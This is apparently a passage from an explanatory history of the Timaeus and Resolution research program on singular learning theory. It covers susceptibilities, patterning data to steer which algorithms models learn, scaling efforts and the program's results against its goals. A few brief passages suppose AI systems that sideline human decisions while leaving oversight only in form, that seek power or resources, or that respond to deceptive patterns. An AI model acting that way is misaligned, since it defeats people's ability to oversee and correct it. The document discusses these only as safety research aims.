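### Two more directions in 2024

In its February 2024 report, Timaeus described developmental interpretability as "always a first step, not the end goal". The end goal was alignment, and Timaeus's researchers were impatient to connect their mathematics to its central problems. They still expected to spend most of 2024 on developmental interpretability. Their tools could already detect when a circuit formed, and they wanted new tools to locate the circuit, interpret it and relate it to other circuits automatically. They also announced two research directions that they expected to take years.

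Structural generalization is the study of how a model's internal structures affect its predictions when the input data changes. Suppose a model that learned to summarize news articles starts receiving medical records. Its summaries may look fine because the same circuits still work, or because a cruder method happens to work on the first few records. Timaeus expected this research to lead to tools for mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags answers that a model produces in an unusual way, even if they look normal. The work required new theory because Watanabe's results on generalization concern new examples from the same source as the training data.

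The geometry of program synthesis is the study of which algorithms a learner favors when several fit the data. It shares its name with the 2021 paper on Turing machines by Clift and colleagues. Timaeus hoped this research would explain goal-directedness and power-seeking in AI systems, for example by showing whether training favors a general habit of acquiring resources over a separate strategy for each task.

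Both directions, neither of which depends on phase transitions, concern how a model's structure relates to its behavior. That relationship became the program's main subject a year later.

### Training data moves to the center

In their February 2025 position paper, *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argued that alignment requires understanding how patterns in training data become structures in a model. They observed that most alignment methods change what a model trains on. Instruction tuning adds examples of requests with good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback adds people's preferences. Developers can't specify the resulting algorithms directly, and two models with the same loss and the same test scores may use different ones. Good test scores are therefore not enough, because the algorithms determine how a model behaves in situations that nobody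 tested.

They were also concerned about real patterns in the data that developers don't want a model to act on. A very capable system might learn from its data that human decisions are comparatively poor. It could then sideline people without openly contradicting them, leaving human oversight in form only. Correcting errors in the data would not remove this pattern, because the pattern would not be an error.

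Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues considered the objection that trial and error may be enough, as it has been for making AI more capable. They replied that engineers needed thermodynamics once they pushed steam engines to extreme pressures and temperatures. Hoogland (2025) gave more detail in a September talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. After a boiler explosion in Norwich killed ten people in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics followed decades later. The example therefore also supports the objection, because the committee gave useful advice without the theory.

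They also considered the objection that nobody will ever understand large networks well enough. They conceded that the degree of understanding needed for safety may well be out of reach, but pointed out that researchers had already found a great deal of interpretable structure in large models using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into features of which only a few are active at once.

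### The S4 correspondence

The position paper builds on the S4 correspondence, a proposed chain linking structure in the data to structure in the loss landscape, then in the learning process, and then in the final algorithms. The induction circuit in the small language model illustrates each link.

A surname that has appeared once in a novel will probably appear again. This kind of repetition is a structure in the data, and it affects the loss landscape because the loss is an average over the training text. Parameter settings that implement an induction circuit predict the surname's second appearance better, so they have a lower loss than similar settings without one. The circuit would not give them this advantage if no phrase ever recurred.

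The loss landscape in turn influences the path of training. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, since this alone lowers the loss a great deal, and formed the induction circuit later. Training ended at weights that contain the whole circuit. Since the circuit's algorithm also works for surnames the model has never seen, it partly determines how the model generalizes.

Some of these links are better established than others. The data affects the loss landscape by definition, but the claim that SLT's measures of the landscape explain the path of SGD still depends on the unproved connection between SGD and Bayesian learning. Architecture also matters, since an ordinary one-layer transformer can't form an induction circuit, whatever text it is trained on, and the choice of optimizer affects the path. Hoogland nevertheless considers data the most important of the three. He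 argued that one architecture trained on different datasets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations.

The correspondence describes how data leads to algorithms, but anyone who wants to design a model has to work backward from the algorithm to the data. That problem may have no unique answer, because the same dataset can produce different algorithms in different training runs. On Cognitive Revolution, Hoogland hoped only that the mapping is invertible "to some extent".

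### Reading and writing

Timaeus used the same framework in its review of 2024, also published in February 2025. It described interpretability as "reading", or inferring a model's algorithms from the geometry of its loss landscape, and alignment as "writing", or choosing training data so that the right algorithms form. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues called this second task patterning and hoped that developers would gradually move from indirect to direct programming of a model's behavior.

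The review called the developmental perspective "central", but noted that one can study development without SLT and use SLT without studying development. The introduction to *SLT for AI Safety*, a series of posts based on the position paper, describes SLT as a starting point for understanding how data determines a model's algorithms and how those algorithms underlie generalization, but it does not mention transitions.

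On the Cognitive Revolution podcast in 2025, Murfet gave one reason for this change of emphasis. Small systems have clear phase transitions, he said, but "nobody really expects to see hundreds of very clear step changes" in large ones. If a large model's training looks smooth overall, researchers need more selective measurements to find changes that affect only some of the data or weights.

Timaeus said its tools had steadily increased in resolution. The local learning coefficient (LLC) applies to a whole network, the refined LLC applies to one of its parts, and the next tool, susceptibilities, gives a number for each head and each token in its context.

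### How susceptibilities work

Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced susceptibilities to this research in *Structural Inference* (2025). A susceptibility describes how the loss associated with one component of a model responds to a small change in the training data. It is the counterpart of a magnet's response to a weak outside field.

For a component C and a token y that follows the context x, the susceptibility is

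χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

A sampler draws many parameter settings near those of the trained model. L is the average loss over all text, φ_C is the rise in L when only C's weights change, and ℓ_xy is the loss on this one token. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two quantities tend to be high together.

Suppose C is a head that helps the model close brackets. Settings that damage the head raise the loss on closing brackets even more than they raise the overall loss. The covariance is then positive and the susceptibility is negative, which means the head "expresses" closing brackets. If a head instead makes a token less likely, damaging the head makes that token more likely, so the susceptibility is positive and the head "suppresses" the token.

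The covariance can also be used to predict how the average of φ_C responds to a change in the data. If the token becomes slightly more common, by h, the loss of each parameter setting changes from L to L + h(ℓ_xy − L). Settings that predict the token badly become less probable in the Bayesian posterior, and the average of φ_C changes by about −nβh × Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L). Researchers can therefore estimate this change from samples around one trained model, without training another.

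Wang and colleagues explain in *Embryology of a Language Model* that a susceptibility is approximately proportional to the rate at which a component's refined LLC changes as the token becomes more common. Susceptibilities therefore directly extend the LLC, the program's first tool. They also let researchers measure structural generalization, one of the directions from 2024. Hoogland described a susceptibility as the first correction to a prediction about a model's behavior when the data changes slightly. Large changes may require further corrections, and he could only hope that a few would be enough.

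### Reading a model with susceptibilities

Wang and colleagues' plots were long and thin because a single direction accounted for 98.8% of the variation in their data at step 900 and 95.2% at the end of training. This direction reflects whether the heads on average express or suppress a token. Most of the more specific structure, including the induction circuit, lies in the small remainder.

They could still measure that structure as it formed. Among tokens that complete a repeated pattern, the share of variation along the second direction rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction heads formed. The spaces and line breaks that later made up the "spacing fin" first separated from the rest of the plot, then rejoined it at one end and later at the other. Tracking changes during training led the researchers to notice a structure they had not been looking for, as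 the founders had hoped in 2023.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a fully trained public language model with 14 million parameters. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, drawn from 13 kinds of text, including code, legal documents and scientific papers. They then connected each token to those with similar susceptibilities and looked for groups with few connections to tokens outside the group.

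The researchers found 510 clusters, which group tokens by their role as well as their identity. An asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics, and parentheses in functions are in a different cluster from those in lists of options. Other clusters contain different tokens with the same role, such as the variables h, u and y after a multiplication sign. A language model wrote the descriptions of the clusters, and the researchers reviewed them. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme fitted more than 90% of the tokens.

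Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters in terms of modes, which are patterns in the data that make certain tokens follow certain contexts. A token's susceptibility is a sum of the model's responses to all the modes, each weighted by how strongly the mode explains that token, minus a constant. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities, and a mode that the model hasn't learned should contribute almost nothing. Nobody has the complete probability distribution of text needed to calculate the real modes, so the link between a particular cluster and a mode remains a hypothesis.

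About half of the clusters, 259 of 510, matched a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in the larger Pythia-70M. This is reassuring because one method uses weights and the other uses activations. But a match requires only that a feature be unusually active on a cluster's tokens, so the feature and the cluster may not represent exactly the same thing.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. Members of the original clusters also tended to have similar susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when the researchers searched for clusters in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358 in each, although one would expect a larger model to have learned more patterns. They suggest that sampling is harder and distances noisier in larger models, and that responses to more modes may blur the clusters.

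This line of work continued after Timaeus's researchers moved to Resolution. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (September 2026) applies susceptibilities to noisy Turing machines. Researchers know the internal structure of these machines exactly, so they can check whether the method finds it. The paper combines the 2024 interest in programs with the newer method of reading internal structure.

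### Choosing data to produce a structure

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reverses the use of susceptibilities in interpretability. Wang and Murfet start with the desired generalization and ask which training data would produce it, rather than starting with a trained model and trying to explain how it will generalize.

Let μ be a list of measurements of a model's structure, such as the refined LLCs of its heads, and let h be a list of the weights given to different kinds of training text. For small changes,

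dμ = χ dh

where χ is a table of susceptibilities with one row for each measurement and one column for each kind of text. To find the data that would produce a desired change dμ, one solves this equation for dh:

dh = χ† dμ

The symbol χ† stands for the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that achieves the target.

Suppose that adding a unit of code raises measurement A by 2 and B by 1, while adding a unit of poetry raises A by 1 and B by 2. Adding two units of code and removing one unit of poetry would then raise A by 3 (4 − 1) and leave B unchanged (2 − 2). In a real model there are far more kinds of text than measurements, so many changes would work, and the pseudoinverse gives the smallest. Some targets may be impossible to reach by reweighting the available data.

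### Controlling the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first tested the method on the language model with about 3 million parameters. Earlier work had shown that the second main direction in the model's table of susceptibilities connects repeated patterns in the text with the induction circuit. Applying the equation in this case means changing the weight of each token according to its position along that direction.

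They scored each token by how induction-like it was and varied the weight of the most induction-like tokens in the loss. That weight was 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the four versions of the experiment, while the least induction-like tokens kept a weight of 1. They trained four models on each version.

With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Removing the induction-like tokens had the side effect of changing the model's responses to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets, and all three altered weightings raised the loss on ordinary text.

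Unsurprisingly, a model without repeated patterns in its training data doesn't form a circuit for them. A researcher who already knew about induction heads could have found the relevant tokens with a simple search for repeated phrases. The experiment does show that susceptibilities can identify suitable tokens and that changing their weights has the predicted effect. To be more useful than a search, the method would have to work for a structure that nobody knows how to describe in advance.

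Calculating the susceptibilities also took about 7.7 billion forward passes, in each of which the model processes one sample. That is roughly 500 times the 15 million or so needed to train the model once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall in larger models. They also suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities, but they had not yet tried this.

In two simpler tests, they altered the data by hand. After they shortened runs of spaces in the text, the spacing fin largely disappeared from the plot. When they turned half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50, a similar fin grew for brackets. These tests support the idea that patterns in data produce matching structures, but they don't test the equation.

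### Choosing between two algorithms

The second main experiment is a harder test because the researchers tried to influence which of two algorithms a model would learn. They used a task that Saphra and her coauthors had studied, in which a small transformer decides whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. For example, "(())" is correct and "))((" is not.

The training data omits every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but incorrect nesting. A model can therefore answer all the training examples correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. When tested on the omitted sequences, a model that checks nesting rejects them and scores close to 1, while a model that counts accepts them and scores close to 0. When Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on the original data, most of them counted, and the average score was 0.310.

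Since both rules achieve the same loss, SLT implies that a Bayesian learner will prefer the rule with the lower LLC. Apart from smaller terms, the odds in favor of rule A over rule B are

n^(λ_B − λ_A)

The original dataset has 200,000 examples, so an LLC difference of 0.5 would favor the simpler rule by about 450 to 1. To make models choose A, one should therefore find training examples that raise B's LLC more than A's.

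Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 sequences in 30 existing models, and compared the three that were best at checking nesting with the three that relied most on counting. Two types of incorrect sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in "(())))". They should raise the LLC of the nesting rule. "Almost equal" sequences have two more parentheses of one kind than the other, and should raise the LLC of the counting rule. The researchers generated thousands of both types and trained 100 new models on each of two modified datasets.

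With additional almost-nested sequences, all 100 models learned to count, and the average score fell to 0.004. These sequences increased the LLC of the nesting rule, as planned, but barely changed that of the counting rule. With additional almost-equal sequences, more models learned to check nesting, and the average score rose to 0.497.

In the second result, the LLC of the counting rule was supposed to rise, but the LLCs of both rules fell. The difference between them still changed in the desired direction because the nesting rule's LLC fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for an equation that assumes tiny ones. They had removed about 37% of the original incorrect sequences when adding the almost-nested ones, and about 67% when adding the almost-equal ones.

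The experiment is the program's best evidence so far for writing. The researchers used a measurement of trained models to find examples that changed what new models learned, even though both rules give the same answer on every one of those examples. The experiment also gives some support for using Bayesian theory to predict the direction of the change in models trained with SGD, but not its size. An ideal Bayesian learner would nearly always choose the same rule unless the two LLCs were very close, whereas ordinary training on the original data produced both rules.

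The difference between the two results matters for alignment. Wang and Murfet could make every model adopt the cruder rule, but couldn't reliably make models adopt the rule that gives the right answer everywhere. They attribute the weaker effect to almost-equal sequences already being more common in the original data. If so, data that resembles what the model has already seen may help a developer least.

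"Patterning: The Dual of Interpretability" discusses alignment only as a future application. For example, if a general tendency to acquire resources were simpler than the intended behavior, patterning might counter that tendency by making it more complex. Researchers would have to identify the tendency in a large model and measure how it responds to data, which is far harder than telling apart two known rules about parentheses.

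### Resolution's aims in 2026

In its launch post, Resolution set out a broader goal than either reading or writing. Its founders wanted more confidence, before anyone trained a superintelligent AI, that it would be aligned. They thought the mainly experimental research at AI companies was unlikely to provide this, because methods that work on current models don't come with reasons to expect they will keep working. The founders wanted such reasons, especially for long real-world tasks that nobody can reproduce in a test.

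The founders described two sources of confidence. One is a better scientific understanding of deep learning, including SLT. The other is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method leads to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behavior given enough data and training time. They don't expect to prove this for neural networks. They plan to prove it under simplifying assumptions and then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as possible.

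The founders did not think any single approach was highly likely to succeed, so they proposed pursuing several together. One that SLT does not cover is "heuristic arguments", which aim to explain mechanistically what models know and to estimate the probability of rare behavior. Some of these theories could make up for the weaknesses of others. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against one another to help a judge decide a question. Game theory might show that the safe strategy is stable once the systems have adopted it. That result would be useful only if training led them to adopt it, and learning theory might show whether it would.

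Automation was the third part of the plan. By June 2026, AI agents could run experiments, and an AI model had recently disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Resolution wanted to combine proofs and experiments because each can expose false progress that the other misses. But its founders acknowledged that models were still worse than the best human researchers at choosing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and the founders were not confident that automation would work in time.

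The equation for patterning shows why the founders expected SLT to supply only the "knobs" for influencing a model, not their settings. Once someone has chosen the target dμ, susceptibilities can help find the data that would produce it, but they don't indicate which target is safe. Wang and Murfet call this the specification problem. In one of their example targets, no component responds to deceptive patterns in the data. Someone still has to decide what counts as deceptive, and a model that doesn't respond to deception might also be unable to warn people about it.

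The 2023 agenda had the same problem, because developers would have needed to know which structures were dangerous. At Resolution, researchers could also use other theories to help with this, so they no longer had to rely on SLT alone to get from understanding a network to aligning it.

### Extension or retreat?

The clearest loss between 2023 and 2026 was the central role of phase transitions. The founders had planned to collect these transitions in a library and sort weights by their part in each one, but neither plan appears in the main statements from 2025 and 2026. Choosing better data also replaced the idea of monitoring a training run and stopping it at a dangerous transition.

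Much else remained, including SLT, the LLC and the comparison with embryology. Hoogland even repeated the most ambitious idea of 2023 in a 2025 talk, comparing the phase transitions that build up a network to the steps that build up a proof. He also illustrated the value of studying transitions with a diagram of how the cells of a zebrafish embryo specialize. The researchers added susceptibilities and patterning to the original program, and the merger added the other theories and the plan for automation.

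One can read this history as a planned extension. The founders already wanted to intervene in training in 2023, and the second phase of their agenda was to develop finer measurements. Susceptibilities, which are derived from the LLC, are such measurements. They may also reveal small transitions that don't show up in a smooth loss curve, which seems to be what Murfet had in mind when he spoke of more selective instruments. Timaeus's remark about a "first step" fits this reading, though it came seven months after the announcement.

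The other reading is that the researchers retreated from their first hypothesis, that phase transitions are common and informative enough to organize the study of a network. Gordon and colleagues analyzed a finished model without using its training history. In the patterning experiments, Wang and Murfet fixed the data before training began, so they didn't need to know when any structure would form. If transitions had proved as useful as the founders hoped, the newer methods would probably depend on them more.

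The change in goals can be seen as an extension of the program's safety goals and its use of SLT, but a retreat from its hypothesis about phase transitions. No experiment refuted that hypothesis, but it remains largely untested in large models because the researchers developed methods that can work whether or not it is true. It could become important again if patterning moves beyond a single change at the start of training. Wang and Murfet want to adjust the data as a model develops, perhaps only during short critical periods. If the same change in the data had a much greater effect at one stage than at another, developers would have a practical reason to identify a model's stages.

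## What has the program delivered against its own promises?

The program met its early goal of showing that its measurements work in small networks, and later applied them to models with billions of parameters. It missed most of the deadlines it set for its goals on larger models and AI safety. It has not published any case of catching a dangerous capability as it formed in a frontier model, one of the most advanced models of its time.

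| Set in | Target | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Find out whether the approach is viable | Early 2024 | Timaeus declared it viable in February 2024, on evidence from small networks |
| 2023 | Concrete new alignment techniques | Mid-2025 | First patterning experiments in January 2026 |
| February 2024 | Analyze GPT-2 | End of 2024 | Apparently no analysis of GPT-2, but estimates for larger models |
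| February 2025 | Finish two projects with AISI | April 2025 | A paper on compression in October 2025; public code but apparently no paper on memorization |
| February 2025 | Apply the tools to models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters | End of 2025 | 6.9 billion in 2025, 9 billion in September 2026 |
| February 2025 | Make current frontier models safer | August 2025 to February 2026 | No published example |

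### From GPT-2 to billions of parameters

When Timaeus set its target for GPT-2, its researchers had accurately estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, but the largest language model they had analyzed had only 3 million. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is about 40 times that size. In November 2024, Hoogland told AXRP that Timaeus was trying to scale its tools to frontier models "as quickly as possible", while Murfet and his students concentrated on theory.

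In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had scaled LLC estimation and related techniques to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". The review did not mention GPT-2. The scaling met the target for size, but estimating one number for a model is much less than analyzing how its structure developed.

Timaeus then aimed for tens of billions of parameters in 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions. The largest models in its published work that year were Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, studied in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025). In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reached 9 billion. Ji and colleagues reviewed this line of work two months later and mentioned no larger model. On the published evidence, the program had still not reached the low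 end of its 2025 target nearly a year after the deadline.

### Why the estimates are costly

An LLC estimate requires many sampling steps, each taking about as much compute as a training step. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026), a study of small networks, uses a typical setup of four sampling chains. Each chain runs for 1,100 steps, of which the first 100 are discarded and every tenth result after that is kept. One estimate therefore takes 4,400 forward and backward passes through the network. About nine times as much sampling gave the same ratios between estimates before and after grokking, within the variation between runs.

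Large models add other difficulties. Sampling takes more memory than training, and researchers have to find suitable settings for the noise and for the pull toward the trained weights. Timaeus met the memory requirement by splitting the model and data across machines, as companies do in training. It also borrowed a technique from ordinary training, adapting the step size to each parameter, which made the results less sensitive to the settings. By Timaeus's rule of thumb, anyone who can train a model can also sample from it, but only a few companies can train a frontier model.

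Timaeus found that a few hundred samples, spread over a handful of chains, often gave consistent results even for large models, and called this "a remarkable empirical fact". One might have expected a model with more parameters to need many more samples.

Simple statistics may explain part of it. The sampler doesn't have to map the whole region around the trained weights, because the LLC depends only on the average rise in the loss. If the region is shaped like a bowl, the rise at one random sample, multiplied by nβ, has an average of λ and a standard deviation of √λ. The typical error of one sample, relative to the answer, is therefore

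√λ / λ = 1/√λ

With an LLC of 10,000, a single sample would usually be within about 1% of the right value. A more complex model would need fewer samples for the same relative accuracy.

This calculation assumes that the samples are independent and come from the right distribution. If all the chains drift out of the region in the same way, their estimates will agree and still be wrong. In May 2024, Murfet told AXRP that it was "actually a mystery" why the standard sampler gives accurate estimates even in deep linear networks. He had presented this as an open problem at a conference on deep learning theory.

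### A test in a billion-parameter model

Nobody knows the true LLC of a large language model, so researchers have to check the estimates against something else. In November 2026, Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared them with the results of mechanistic interpretability. The more a computation depends on a component, the more harm deleting that component should do, and the less freedom its weights should have to vary.

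Ji and colleagues named three obstacles to this comparison. No one had used other methods to identify a circuit in a pretrained language model, so there was nothing to check the geometry against. No one had established how far a sampler could move the weights before it was effectively measuring a different model. And near the trained weights, the estimate depends mostly on Fisher information, a standard measure of how sharply a model's predictions change with its weights, so it was unclear whether SLT added anything to ordinary curvature.

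The experiment used Pythia-1B, which has 154 public checkpoints. The model's task was to close nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")". The finished model ranked the correct closing bracket first only 59.5% of the time, although most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also allowed.

To find the circuit, the researchers deleted each of the model's 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs (blocks that process the information at each token separately) in turn. They assigned 26 of these components to five stages, which encode the current bracket, update a record of the open brackets, read which type must close next, convert that into a closing bracket, and shape the final prediction. Removing the signals that carry the record lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random signals of the same dimension barely changed it. This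 is good evidence that the model uses the record.

The standard sampler failed on this model. None of its 48 chains stayed in the region that preserved the model's predictions. With the reference software's settings, the estimated LLC was negative in at least 21 of 24 cases. With settings from the researchers' earlier sweep, the full model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 it would get by guessing at random among its 50,304 tokens. Keeping the chains in the region would have required a pull about 7,000 times stronger than the software's setting.

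This is a serious warning about estimating at large scale, but it doesn't refute Timaeus's estimates. Ji and colleagues tested the plain sampler, while Urdshals and colleagues used one that adapts its step size to each parameter.

At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates from Ji and colleagues' own, more local method ranked the components similarly to deletion, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean identical rankings). On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

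Between neighboring training checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of deleting it. But the correlation was nearly the same, 0.50, when the researchers replaced each component's deletion effects with the model-wide median. Total curvature therefore mostly followed a trend shared by the entire network, and is little help in identifying which component is changing.

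A count of the tightly constrained directions, which is closer to what the LLC is meant to measure, was more specific to each component. But it barely tracked changes in the importance of the circuit's components (a correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.47 for other components). Ji and colleagues suggest that a circuit component grows stronger along directions that are already constrained, without adding to the count.

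The most successful measure was the curvature of the loss as a component's output is scaled slightly up or down. It had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of deleting the component, which is not very surprising, since deletion scales the output to zero. Calculating this curvature does not require SLT.

Within the region where predictions were preserved, effects beyond ordinary curvature typically made up about 0.03% of the estimate. The features that most distinguish singular models from regular ones with some unused parameters, such as valleys where the loss rises as the fourth power of distance, therefore contributed almost nothing, though the LLC can still be useful as a count of constrained directions. Curvature terms involving pairs of components were weakly associated with how the pair interacted when both were deleted (0.16, compared with 0.05 for control pairs). The study covers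 only one model and one artificial task, so these numbers could be quite different elsewhere.

### Measuring a model and following its training

Wang, Donoway and Murfet measured their 9-billion-parameter model only after training, so their measurements don't show how it developed. Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC at many Pythia checkpoints, but they compared it with how far they could compress the model, not with the formation of particular structures.

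In the compression study, the LLC rises with training and is linearly related to compressibility over much of the run. This does not establish the claim, made in the description of a 2025 episode of Cognitive Revolution, that Timaeus identified "critical phase changes" in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues come closest to following development in a large model, because they compared its geometry with a known circuit at every checkpoint.

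Following a model through training also multiplies the computation needed. At 4,400 passes each, estimates for all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B would take about 678,000 passes, while training the model took 143,000 steps. A sampling pass can use much less text than a training step, so the estimates need not take five times as much computing time as training. Researchers could use fewer checkpoints, but might then miss changes. After the earliest steps, Pythia's checkpoints are already 1,000 steps apart, so several structures could form between two of them. The small language model in which researchers found five stages had a checkpoint every 10 steps.

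All these studies used checkpoints from training runs that had already ended. To stop a dangerous run, developers would have to take and interpret the measurements during training.

### Two projects with the AI Security Institute

Timaeus planned to finish its two projects with AISI by April 2025. They were meant to show that SLT could help with immediate safety problems. The first, "singular psychometrics", aimed to tell memorization from general learning in models with the same test score. Storing many separate answers would probably constrain more of a model's weights than learning one general rule, so the LLC might distinguish the two.

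In an early 2025 update to donors, Timaeus said it had moved straight to this project, partly because its Manifund proposal had not raised the full amount. It expected to finish by the end of March. The code is public as Gradient Institute's *Analysis Tools for Singular Psychometrics*. It can relate the LLC to the loss across Pythia models of different sizes, and look for a few underlying factors that explain how their losses on individual tokens change during training.

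The code's documentation cites "Psychometrics for Pythia", a 2025 manuscript by Carroll, Hoogland, Murfet and four others, without naming a journal or preprint. It does not seem to have been published. Without the manuscript, outsiders can't judge whether the LLC separates memorization from generalization on a real test.

The second project, on how far a thief could compress a stolen model, led to *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which appeared six months after the target date. Its main method is quantization, which rounds each weight to one of n_q fixed values, so that storing a weight takes log₂ n_q bits.

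Rounding moves the weights slightly, so a model tolerates it better if many nearby settings work equally well. If a model has d parameters and its loss may rise by ε, Urdshals and colleagues estimate that it needs about

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

Suppose a model has a million parameters and ε is about 0.001, so that log₂(1/ε) is about 10. A regular model, with λ = 500,000, needs 5 bits per weight, while a singular model with λ = 100,000 needs 1. The argument is informal because it compares only the volumes of a rounding cell and the region of good settings, and a cell can stick out of a region that has a larger volume.

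They also proved a more exact result about sending data in two parts, first a description of a model and then the data encoded with it. One such code is longer than a code built from the true distribution by λ log n, to leading order. The same complexity penalty appears in the free energy formula.

Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia models more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. As training went on, the estimated LLC rose, and the models needed more distinct weight values to stay within that limit. After the researchers left out some checkpoints, a straight line fitted the relationship between the two quantities over a large range of checkpoints (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

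This check is useful because rounding weights doesn't involve the LLC sampler. But both quantities rise during training, and two rising curves often have a high correlation whatever the reason. Comparing models with similar amounts of training but different LLCs would be more convincing. The paper also describes the relationship as linear in bits in one place and linear in n_q in another. It can't be exactly linear in both, though the difference is small over a narrow range.

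Urdshals and colleagues warn that their estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values. They describe the work as a path toward finding the limits of compression. A company could not use the straight line alone to tell how small a thief could make its model. An increase of 0.5 in the loss is also large because it multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 0.61 on average.

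### Safety in practice

In February 2025, Timaeus hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months. The first practical use of patterning came in September 2026, at Resolution, on a reward model built from Google's Gemma 2 9B. A reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use it to train language models. Reward models often favor long or elaborately formatted answers.

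Wang and colleagues calculated how each of 74,508 training comparisons affected the model's bias toward longer or more heavily formatted answers, then reweighted the comparisons and retrained the model. The retrained model relied less on style. Its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the better answer was, and overall accuracy stayed about the same.

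The change had a side effect on prompts that a model should answer, where the better response is often much longer than a refusal. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% in the test cases where the helpful answer also had the advantage in style. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to a small class of training examples in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and confirmed this with an experiment. The ability to trace a failure to particular examples is an advantage of the method.

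They also used the same weights to reduce the bias in a 27-billion-parameter model without measuring that model's susceptibilities. This could greatly reduce the compute the technique needs at large scales, at least for models of the same family. But Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and the researchers knew about the bias from an ordinary benchmark.

The original aim was much more ambitious. Hoogland described it in 2023 as preventing the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. No publication from the program describes an attempt, successful or not, to detect a dangerous capability or value as it formed in a frontier model, so the idea remains untested. The experiments study harmless abilities, such as repeating phrases and matching brackets, mostly in small models.

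### Can the method give early warning?

In the comments on the 2023 post by Hoogland and colleagues, Mikhail Samin asked about early warning. Murfet replied that in toy models the learning coefficient had changed before performance did, but perhaps not early enough to detect a structure when it starts to form. He also guessed that researchers could understand a structure from the network at the transition, without going back through each step of training.

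That guess might be enough for interpretability but not for safety. If a capability is dangerous as soon as it works, developers need a warning before then, or at least before anyone uses the model. A measurement that changes shortly before test scores do would help only if developers could interpret it and respond in time.

The later work on large models offers little evidence either way. Ji and colleagues compared geometry and deletion effects at the same checkpoints, which doesn't show whether one changes before the other. Their chains that drifted away from the trained model broadly tracked how well the network represented the distance to the last open bracket. But the correlation fell to 0.02 when they compared changes between neighboring checkpoints, so the measurement didn't indicate when the representation improved.

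### Could the research make AI more capable?

Samin also asked whether predicting transitions would help people advance AI capabilities, and Murfet's reply did not address this. Timaeus acknowledged the risk when it launched in October 2023. It was seeking advice from other alignment researchers and organizations, and it promised to have "institutional forms" in place to manage it by the end of its first research sprint. Its February 2024 progress report does not describe any such forms. Timaeus did say it decided project by project whether to publish.

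In May 2024, Murfet told AXRP that the group had discussed the tradeoff at length and prioritized theoretical work that seemed to help alignment enough to justify the risk. But he admitted that he had no "very systematic way of dealing with this question". He thought theory was especially hard to judge in advance because one discovery can suddenly explain many experiments, and he said his answer might look foolish within six months.

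Murfet's main argument was that the danger of a better theory depends on what limits progress in AI. If companies can reach dangerous capabilities without any deep new insight, the theory will add little to the danger. But if progress stalls, a theory of how data creates structure could help them restart it by designing better architectures. Murfet said the group would then have to reconsider.

Murfet thought capabilities had so far needed essentially no theory, while alignment might be impossible without it. He said it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face catastrophe and then learn that a modest number of people could have prevented it with a few years of hard thinking. This argument for doing the research depends on alignment needing theory. Murfet accepted that he would change his view if experiments alone were solving alignment while capabilities had stalled.

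In the applications since then, the two kinds of progress are hard to separate. Better reward models can make commercial products more useful as well as less biased. Knowing how far a model can be compressed helps a company assess the risk of theft, but could also help it run the model more cheaply. By February 2024, Timaeus had presented its work at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, the companies best placed to use it for safety but also well placed to use it for capabilities.
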